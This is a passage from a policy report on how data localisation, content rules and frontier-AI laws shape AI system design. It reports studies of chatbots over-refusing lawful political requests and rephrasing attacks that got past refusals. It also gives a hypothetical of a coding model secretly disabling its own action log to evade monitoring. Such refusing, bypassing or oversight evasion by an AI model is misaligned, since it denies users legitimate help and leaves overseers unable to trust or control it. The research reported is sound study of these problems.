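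The German Medical Association (2026) asked lawmakers either to drop the move or to copy the AI Act's high-risk requirements into device law, along with the duties of hospitals that use the systems. Copying them would answer much of the industry's complaint about parallel requirements, since companies would have one law to follow. Engineers would still have to build in the logs and human oversight. If lawmakers choose neither, a developer that starts designing these features now for August 2028 may find that EU law no longer requires them.

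## Data localisation and encryption keys

Data localisation rules can split a system that would otherwise be the same for users everywhere. Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, found that 40 countries had close to 100 such rules by early 2023. More than two thirds required companies to store and process data locally and banned sending it abroad.

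### Forms of localisation

| Requirement | Example | What the company has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years | A second copy, while the main system stays abroad |
| Local storage only | China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" there | A separate database |
| Local processing | Indonesia requires companies to manage, process and store data there, with some exceptions | Servers that can run the whole service |
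| Local control of keys | Apple keeps the encryption keys for Chinese customers' accounts in China | Separate key storage, and perhaps a local operator |

The first three examples come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some rules are less strict than a full ban on transfers. Australia, for instance, requires health records to stay in the country but lets patients and registered health providers open them from abroad.

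A server in Shanghai can hold encrypted files that nobody in China can read if the only key is in California. A government that wants to read the files therefore gains little from requiring local storage unless it can also get the keys. Localisation may also be unnecessary if a government only wants to inspect records. In 2021, for example, Brazil began requiring payment companies to give regulators access to their data, wherever they store it.

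In a 2022 survey by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, 85 companies estimated how much localisation would raise their data management costs. The average was about 16 per cent for a rule requiring a local copy and 55 per cent for one requiring local storage and banning transfers. The second figure is misleading because Del Giovane and colleagues counted every company that said it would stop operating as a cost increase of 500 per cent. These companies made up 8 per cent of the sample under the stricter rule, and so account for about 40 of the 55 percentage points. A ban on transfers may therefore drive a few companies out of a market but raise costs for the others by much less than 55 per cent.

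### Who can open an iCloud account

iCloud is Apple's service for storing photos, backups and other files. The cryptographer Matthew Green proposed a simple test of who controls such files in *Apple in China* (2018). Suppose a customer destroys their phone and forgets their password. If the company can still restore the files, the company has the keys.

By default, Apple keeps the keys to most iCloud data in its data centres, so it can restore that data. Since December 2022, it has offered Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys for most data only on the customer's devices. With this end-to-end encryption, Apple stores the files but can't read them, so neither the police nor a hacker can get their contents from its servers. Some data, such as saved passwords and health records, has this protection by default.

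### Apple in China

Until February 2018, Apple kept the keys for Chinese accounts in the United States, and Chinese police had to go through the American legal system to get their contents. New Chinese laws required a Chinese company to operate cloud services for Chinese customers and store their data in China. Apple transferred the service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company that a provincial government had set up, and moved the keys to China as well. Nellis and Cadell (2018), in *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*, report that Apple said it alone would control the keys, and that these keys would not open accounts outside China.

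Apple's control of the keys gives customers limited protection, because Chinese police can issue a warrant without a court's approval. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* also tells customers that GCBD may have access to their data and may disclose it under the law. From mid-2013 to mid-2017, Apple received 176 Chinese requests for account data and provided no content. Apple reports that in the second half of 2025 it received 441 requests from mainland China and provided content in response to 293. The figures don't show what the police were investigating, but they strongly suggest that the move made content easier to obtain.

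The change of operator also apparently resolved a legal conflict that no change to the encryption could have resolved. American law prohibited Apple from giving customers' data to Chinese police, while Chinese law required companies to hand it over. According to *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*, which quotes a 2021 New York Times investigation, Chinese authorities now ask GCBD for the data, and Apple believes this shields it from the American law.

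The investigation also found that China had refused to approve the French devices that Apple normally uses to store keys. Apple built its own devices from older iPhone software and Apple TV hardware (Hackett, 2021, *Apple’s unholy compromises in China*). China may have considered the French devices too hard to break into, or it may have distrusted foreign security equipment. Apple said its Chinese data centres had its most sophisticated protections, but security researchers had concerns about the new design.

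### Apple in the United Kingdom

The British case began with a demand for access to data rather than a rule about where to store it. British law lets the government secretly order a company to maintain the ability to provide data when the company receives a warrant. This order is called a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that Apple received one in January 2025 covering encrypted backups worldwide.

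In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users. Apple said it would now hold the keys to ten categories of their data, including photos, notes and backups. Another 15 categories remained end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage and FaceTime. But a backup may contain copies of messages, so the police can sometimes obtain messages from a backup that they could not intercept in transit. Apple couldn't turn the feature off remotely for existing users, and said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts.

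Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. The tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first challenge in October, after circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

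On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The notice remains secret, so what is known about its scope comes from press reports.

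| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the keys to most data before | Apple, in the United States | Apple, or only the user's devices if the user had chosen Advanced Data Protection |
| Who holds them by default now | Apple says it does, in China | Apple |
| How the authorities get content | They ask GCBD, with no need for a court | They send Apple a warrant |
| Advanced Data Protection in 2026 | Included in the terms of service | Closed to new users |

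The last row is surprising. When Apple announced the option, Pfefferkorn (2022) doubted in *Some Thoughts About Apple's New Advanced Data Protection Feature* that it would ever reach China. The Chinese terms now include it, so a customer in Shanghai may be able to stop GCBD from viewing their photos, although a new customer in London cannot stop Apple from viewing theirs. But the terms don't prove that the Chinese version is as secure as the version offered elsewhere, and customers have to turn the option on.

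The British variant needed only an edge change, because Apple's software already supported both kinds of protection and Apple just had to remove an option. The Chinese variant needed a new operator, new data centres and new key hardware, which is closer to a core change. If Britain had insisted on access to accounts worldwide, removing the option only in Britain would not have been enough, and Apple might also have faced the conflict with American law that the FTC's chairman warned about.

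### Chatbots and cars

A company can usually comply with a local-processing rule without retraining its language model. It copies the model to servers in each region and sends each conversation to the nearest permitted copy. Some companies offer this even where no law requires it. EU privacy law allows transfers abroad under certain conditions, but many European businesses prefer to keep their data in the region. When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, it said that requests from business customers' own software would stay in the region and that it would not retain the text of those requests.

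Keeping copies of a model in several regions creates a security risk. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are then in more data centres, and a thief needs to break into only one.

Localisation has a larger effect on training. Under Chinese rules from 2021, carmakers must store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Important data includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Tesla set up a data centre in China that year. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China wouldn't let Tesla send training video abroad and that the American government wouldn't let it train its software in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

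Together, the two restrictions left Tesla no lawful place to train on its own Chinese recordings. Neither government had prescribed how a car should drive, but their rules could affect its driving because internet videos may show too few local signs or unusual junctions. A company that may train in both places can train a general model abroad, then continue training it in China on local data. It ends up with two driving models but has to repeat only the last part of the training.

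### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model at several sites without pooling their data. Suppose hospitals in Boston, Berlin and Seoul want to improve software that reads X-rays. One round works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy briefly on its own X-rays.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights back to the coordinator and keeps the X-rays.
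4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting hospitals with more X-rays more heavily.
5. The average becomes the new model, and the next round begins.

If Boston has 6,000 X-rays, Berlin 3,000 and Seoul 1,000, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose that after local training one weight is 0.60 in Boston, 0.40 in Berlin and 0.90 in Seoul. Its new value is (0.6 × 0.60) + (0.3 × 0.40) + (0.1 × 0.90) = 0.57. The coordinator does this for every weight, often over hundreds of rounds.

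The method doesn't guarantee privacy. Researchers have reconstructed training images from the changes that a site sends back. Sites can reduce this risk by adding random noise to their changes, but this makes the model less accurate. They can also encrypt the changes so that the coordinator sees only the total, though it's then harder to notice a site that sends harmful ones. Even without encryption, the coordinator can't look through the training data for errors, so a safety problem in one hospital's data is harder to find.

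Localisation law doesn't seem to have driven the early adoption of federated learning. Google's researchers introduced it in 2016 and soon tested it on Android's keyboard, where it let phones improve word suggestions without uploading what people typed. They wanted to protect privacy and reduce the amount of data sent, and both reasons apply within a single country. Medical researchers had similar reasons, since hospitals have to keep patient records confidential even where the law allows them to send data abroad. In the EXAM project, 20 institutions in several countries used federated learning to train a model that predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, and on average it performed 16 per cent better than models trained at a single site.

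Localisation may give companies another reason to use the method, but whether using it makes them compliant depends on the law. A regulator could treat the weights as exported data if someone could recover personal information from them. For large language models, every site would also need enough computing power to train a copy.

### Detecting misuse across borders

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to prepare an attack on a bank and divides the work among accounts in Germany, India and Brazil. One account asks how the bank's software works, another writes a program and the third drafts an email to employees. Each conversation might look harmless on its own. An investigator who could see all three might notice that the accounts share a payment card or that one continues another's work.

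| What the company faces | Combining logs | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Possible anywhere | Any team can do it |
| Local storage with conditions on transfers | Possible if the company meets the conditions | May take longer |
| Local storage and processing with no transfers | Only within each country | Needs local staff or special permission |
| Keys held only by users | Impossible for the encrypted content | Depends on users' help and on data outside the encryption |

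Even under a strict localisation rule, a company can send its detection software to each region and run it on the local logs. It may also be able to share information that identifies no customer, such as a sample of malicious code or a description of a new trick. But it would miss patterns that appear only across accounts in different regions, unless the law let it export something like scrambled card numbers. A regulator may also treat reading a log from abroad as a data transfer.

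End-to-end encryption restricts detection more than localisation does. Pfefferkorn points out that Apple can't scan end-to-end encrypted files for images of child abuse. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on customers' devices before they were uploaded, but dropped it after criticism. A chatbot that runs in a data centre can't offer quite the same protection, because the model needs to process readable text. But a company that deletes every conversation immediately, as some business customers want, also loses the evidence it would need to investigate misuse.

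### Research on localisation and cybersecurity

The most detailed research on this problem concerns ordinary cybersecurity. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) examined how localisation affects an organisation's own security work, its use of outside security companies and its exchange of information with others. They concluded that localising personal data could harm 13 of the 14 groups of security measures in ISO 27002, an international standard. For example, a company that can't combine login records from two countries may not notice that someone has used the same stolen password in both.

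*Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024) added an analysis based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Both papers base their arguments on how security teams work and do not compare break-ins before and after a country adopted localisation. They identify plausible ways localisation could cause harm, but the count of 13 doesn't show how large the harm is, because it includes every measure that localisation disrupts, whether slightly or severely.

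Companies described similar problems when Del Giovane and colleagues interviewed 11 of them, most with headquarters in G7 countries, about payments, cloud computing and air travel. Payment companies said that their fraud detection works better with more data. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, estimates that strict localisation could make fraud models 50 per cent less effective. Companies would save money if governments relaxed the rules, so these estimates need independent checks. But it is credible that pooling data across countries improves detection, and the same would apply to AI misuse, because the rarest attacks leave too few traces in any one country.

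### The case for localisation

Governments give several reasons for data localisation, including privacy, access for regulators, national security and support for domestic industry. Their concern about foreign access to data is realistic. In the second half of 2025, American national security orders for content covered between 77,500 and 77,999 Apple accounts. Apple doesn't report where those customers lived, but a foreign government could reasonably worry that some were its citizens.

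Moving servers abroad may not keep data from American authorities, because a 2018 American law lets them order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. A local operator, or encryption keys that the American company can't use, would give stronger protection. But a local operator can expose customers' data to their own government, as in China. Keys held only by the customer protect against both governments.

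Separate systems can also limit the damage from a break-in. If keys stored in China open only Chinese accounts, someone who steals them can't use them to read files from accounts in other countries. Local systems may keep working during a dispute. Green observed that if Apple had kept the keys in California, it could have made every Chinese account unreadable at once.

War can reverse this argument. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let government agencies move data to foreign clouds. Early in the invasion, a Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. A country that fears losing either its foreign connections or its own data centres needs copies both at home and abroad. It can keep both under a rule that requires a local copy, but not under a ban on transfers.

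## National rules on what a chatbot may say and do

Data localisation mostly affects where a chatbot runs, but China also regulates its answers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

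### China's test for chatbots

A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set pass marks for chatbots since November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped draft it. GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but this one supports the registration process, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the 31 types of risk that the standard covers. They include subversion and separatism, but also pornography, discrimination, defamation and the theft of trade secrets.

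| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are free of them |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The last row stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The questions in that bank include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse at most 15 out of 300. Companies therefore need a model that can discuss the political system in terms the regulator accepts, which is harder to build than a list of forbidden words. They must also update the question banks every month, so a model that has passed may need more work later.

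The standard affects three stages of development, starting with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, a company must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter everything it has collected. When inspectors read 4,000 or more items by hand, they should find no problem in at least 96 per cent of them.

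In the second stage, post-training, the standard suggests that developers train the model on risky questions and on examples that people have labelled for safety. The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's original output, before any other program has processed it, so a company can't use an output filter to help a model pass. Standing instructions might still help, since they work before the model answers and the definition of original output doesn't clearly exclude them.

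Filters are the last safeguard. A model that barely passes testing may still give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 provocative questions, and a service with millions of users would need to catch many such answers. The standard requires companies to screen what users type and to suspend people who keep entering forbidden content. It also recommends keeping a library of at least 10,000 keywords for safety assessments and updating it weekly. Companies must employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, so staffing costs rise with the number of users.

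Regulators have enforced the rules on both data sourcing and content filtering. Pan and Xu cite official reports on a 2025 campaign in which Baichuan, a Chinese developer, stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

China's training data rule is the most likely to make developers split a model into separate versions early in development, because a base model trained on unfiltered text can't comply later. But the rule doesn't conflict with other countries' rules, which are less strict and don't require models to learn from the material China excludes. A model trained on filtered data is therefore lawful elsewhere too, though it may know less.

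### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had removed posts about from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

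The models differed in accuracy as well as in refusals. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Chinese training text probably explains some of this, since the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups also behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, which general caution or weaker engineering wouldn't explain. ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 measures took effect, which suggests regulation matters. However, ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause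 of the difference.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They sent all 216 versions in English to four Chinese and four American models.

| Setting of the request | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
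|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Chinese law isn't the only possible reason for such a gap, given the American models' 22.9 per cent. The American developers may have made their models careful with users who could face arrest, though the experiment didn't test this.

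The Chinese models also refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, a kind of speech the censors often tolerated. Three of the four models could reliably tell criticism from mobilisation when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so confusion between the two doesn't explain the refusals. One possible reason is that developers risk punishment if an answer is too permissive but risk little if it is too cautious. If so, a vague rule can produce a more restrictive design than the government needs.

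Counting only open refusals can miss many restricted answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by pointing the user to official channels. In English, 2 per cent did.

### Whether the restriction is in the weights or in a filter

Neither study can distinguish refusals the model learned from those imposed by a separate program. Researchers can better tell them apart by running a model's published weights on their own computers, where the company's online filters don't operate.

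In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model still censored its answers when they ran it this way. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models didn't treat as harmful. In 97 per cent of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China. It openly refused the rest. Alibaba's QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the same prompts. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers selected prompts that R1 censored. Even so, two companies under the same law seem to have built very different amounts of restriction into their models' weights.

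Other experiments suggest that much of the restriction enters during post-training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on 90 questions chosen because the models often answered them falsely. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. They produced more of it when the researchers had them continue ordinary text instead of replying as a chatbot, the role that post-training teaches.

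*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of an earlier Qwen model. The researchers adjusted the base model until its internal activity matched the post-trained model's on harmless text. The match held on other subjects but failed on ones that are sensitive in China. The same procedure on Llama 2, an American model, produced no such failure. These results are consistent with post-training having changed how Qwen handles those subjects, but they can't show whether Alibaba intended the change.

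The evidence of filters is equally direct. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K2.6 answered questions about company reports. Moonshot's service rejected 20 of the questions as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the researchers sent the same requests through an intermediary. Eight of the 20 were about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. DeepSeek's service also rejected questions about Moutai, with the error message "Content Exists Risk".

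Chinese developers therefore use both filters and training, as the national standard encourages. The filters seem cruder, since they block questions about a drinks company's revenue, but a developer can change them in minutes. The trained behaviour stays in every copy of the weights, but it isn't permanent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that altered R1 to answer political questions without retraining it from scratch, while largely preserving its other abilities.

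### Companion chatbots in China and California

China's political content rules have no close American counterpart, so companion chatbots are a better case for comparing how the two countries treat the same danger. These products act as a friend, partner or relative, and officials in both China and California worry about users who become dependent on them or talk to them about suicide. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and China's measures on human-like AI followed on 15 July.

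The Chinese column below draws mainly on *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Subject | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | For all users | For known minors, and wherever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human |
| Reminders during long use | After every two hours, plus a pop-up at signs of dependence | At least every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break |
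| Crisis steps | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; if life is at risk, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Follow a published protocol against suicidal content and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Human takeover | In the draft, but not in the final text | Not required |
| Age checks | The company must identify minors and give them a separate mode | No general duty to check; extra duties apply if the company knows that the user is a minor |
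| Virtual partners for minors | Banned, as are virtual relatives | Allowed, with limits on sexual content |

China's draft of December 2025 required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) called "striking and logistically complicated". This would have been the hardest requirement to implement. Companies would have needed trained staff on duty day and night, and more of them as they gained users. The final measures instead require "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

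That duty still affects the design more than California's. The company has to collect emergency contacts when users register, and decide how sure the software must be before anyone calls them. Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 500 are in danger in a given month, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those 500 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 450 people in danger and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A false alarm in California shows someone a hotline number they don't need, while one in China could reveal a private conversation to the user's family. Engineers might therefore use a more sensitive detector for the Californian version, or add a second check in China before contacting anyone.

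One product could nevertheless meet both laws, because neither forbids what the other requires. It would remind all users every two hours that they were talking to an AI and should take a break, give crisis numbers for the user's location, contact a relative if a life was at risk, and not offer virtual partners to minors. The company would publish its crisis protocol for California and file its safety assessment in China. But the Chinese measures also ban political content, so Californians would get a companion that avoided Chinese politics and asked for their age and an emergency contact. Many would choose a competitor, so a company serving both markets would probably build a version for each.

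It has little legal reason to do otherwise. Latham & Watkins think the Chinese measures are unlikely to apply to companies abroad, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft didn't cover Chinese companies' products for overseas users.

The two laws differ most in what they treat as the harm. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), a comparison based on China's draft measures, argues that American law leaves the relationship up to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. China's final measures prohibit companies from "excessively catering to users" and from inducing dependence. A filter that reads one message at a time can recognise a suicide threat, but it can't easily recognise flattery that works over several months. To comply,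 a developer might have to use post-training to change how the model behaves in every conversation.

Some companies responded by withdrawing features. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that on the day the measures took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down customised personas that millions of people had used, after ten days' notice. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features because of the new rules. Users lost these personas before anyone could find out whether a safer version would have worked.

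### Grok and limits that depend on location

A company can switch off a feature in some countries and keep it in others. In January 2026, the social network X did this with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after users had used it to undress people in photographs without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations.

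X responded with two limits. It announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images were illegal. Only the second limit made the design vary by location. Both were edge changes, which X could make within days because it didn't have to retrain the image model.

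Blocking by location works poorly against this harm because the software checks where the user is, but the person in the picture may live somewhere else. A man in a country without a ban could still make an image of a woman in London, despite the stricter law there. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app still produced such images, so X had restricted one way of reaching the model but not the model itself. Changing a chatbot's behavior by location works better when the safeguard protects the user, as with a reminder to take a break.

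### Truthful output and discrimination law

In the cases so far, one design could satisfy the rules, even if companies prefer variants. The US government believes it has found a real conflict inside the United States. In a December 2025 order, the president argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. The FTC built on this argument in its July 2026 proposed statement on consumer deception.

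Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, and mostly left out ordinary chatbots. Developers of the covered systems and companies using them had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful differences in treatment or impact between groups.

Often the two aims don't compete. If an employer trains a model on its past hiring decisions and its managers used to reject women, the model learns to predict the managers' choices. Correcting this bias makes the model better at predicting who would do the job well.

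The harder case is an accurate prediction that affects groups differently. Suppose a model correctly predicts which applicants can lift 30 kg, and fewer women than men pass. American discrimination law generally lets the employer use the result if the job involves lifting 30 kg, but an employer hiring for a desk job should stop using the test. Nobody has to misstate what a person can lift in either case. Colorado's act covered only *unlawful* differences, so it regulated how companies chose and used predictions and didn't require equal results for every group.

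A true conflict would require a more unusual state law, such as one that made the model report that equal shares of men and women could lift 30 kg. If federal law prohibited false reports, no single output could satisfy both. Even then, the company might be able to show the original prediction next to an adjusted score and label each one. The FTC accepts in its statement that honesty about a model's design may prevent deception. One model could therefore have satisfied both Colorado's act and a federal duty of truthfulness, though the company might have had to give up some uses of it.

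The dispute has also lost much of its immediate importance. Colorado postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review instead of the broad duty to prevent discrimination. The federal argument now matters more as a warning to other states.

Chinese content rules are more likely to conflict with a duty of truthfulness. A presidential order of July 2025 tells American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users seek facts. Qwen3's false answers about Xinjiang would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the order covers only government purchases, and a developer could in principle train one model to follow Chinese limits only when instructed to. No single model could satisfy both countries if China required its weights to lack knowledge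 that the United States required them to contain. China's data filtering comes close to the first requirement, but no American law imposes the second.

### Models and filters that read a written policy

Developers can handle national differences more easily by keeping the rules in a written policy outside the model. Older filters learn one rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. Newer filters take the written rule as input. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models of this kind under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer supplies a policy in ordinary language along with a message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy.

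A chatbot company could use such a filter for a rule on Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany but generally legal in the United States:

1. The service works out that the user is in Germany and loads the German policy.
2. The chatbot drafts an answer.
3. The filter reads the policy, the conversation and the draft.
4. It allows the draft, blocks it or asks for another, and records the reason.

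If German law changes, the company edits the document. It can also put the policy in the chatbot's standing instructions, so the model takes it into account while writing. Another of OpenAI's methods trains a model to recall a safety policy and reason about it before answering. Because the model learns that policy during training, a separate version for each country would again require more training.

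When filters that read a written policy work well, maintaining a separate version of a chatbot for another country costs little more than writing and testing a document. Conflicting rules about a chatbot's answers would therefore rarely force a company to leave a market.

Testing national policies may cost more than writing them. A company that tested 30 policies with 2,000 questions each would have to check 60,000 answers, in many languages, after every major update. The filter also makes every answer slower and more expensive, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI also acknowledged that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate on complex risks.

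A written policy is also only as clear as the law behind it. Engineers can describe Holocaust denial fairly precisely, but the meaning of "undermining national unity" depends on officials' judgment, which can change. The company will probably instruct a model applying that phrase to be cautious in unclear cases. Users can also get around restrictions by rewording their requests. Liu and colleagues took requests that Chinese models had refused in English and used an automated search to rephrase them. These requests came from a separate set on topics such as surveillance and election manipulation. In preliminary results, the models helped in 74.5 per cent of cases after rephrasing. The study didn't test filters that read a written policy, but these also interpret language and could be vulnerable to similar rephrasing.

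A policy can restrict what a model reveals much more easily than it can restore what training has suppressed. Casademunt and colleagues found that instructing the Qwen3 models to be completely honest was not among the most reliable ways to get the truth, and none of their methods removed every false answer. A company that wants one model for many countries should therefore start with a well-informed, fairly open model and add national limits around it. China's standard makes that difficult because it regulates the training data and requires tests of the model's unfiltered output.

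## Oversight rules for the most capable AI models

China's chatbot standard affects how developers train a model, because its tests use the model's unfiltered answers. Rules on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, leave engineers much more freedom. Most require a company to write a plan for managing these risks and then follow it.

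### Five sets of rules on severe risk

Lawmakers usually identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in operations such as additions or multiplications. California, New York and South Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic" (large-scale) risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

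| Rules | Who they cover | Risks | Evidence | Who sees it | Technical measure named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Model tests, risk estimates, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | The AI Office | Examples only, such as filtering training data |
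| California's SB 53 | Developers above the threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Safety framework, report on each new model, risk assessments, incident reports | The public and the state's emergency office | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports | The public and an office in the state's financial regulator | None |
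| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above the threshold whose systems meet further criteria | Safety risks throughout the system's life | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | The science ministry | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework and voluntary commitments | Nobody by law; 17 companies signed the commitments in December 2024 | Many, including weapons and loss of control | Companies promise safety tests and more openness | No fixed recipient | Recommendations only |

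All five sets of rules address process, not design, and China's are not binding. The two American laws give a company's own plan legal force. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little, although it must address every subject on the list and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. The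 new maximums are small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

California came closer to imposing a design rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

New York requires developers to report one kind of alignment failure, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. For example, if a model that writes code for its developer secretly switches off the log of its own actions, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours. But the developer has to notice it first, and the reporting duty doesn't specify how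 closely it must monitor its models. A company that monitors its models carefully may therefore file more reports than a careless competitor.

California allows 15 days for most incident reports, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but a developer could meet both with one report filed within 72 hours. New York's regulator may also accept reporting under a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes an Illinois law built on the same elements. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard of the three states. This is plausible because most of the cost of a framework or report doesn't depend on the number of users.

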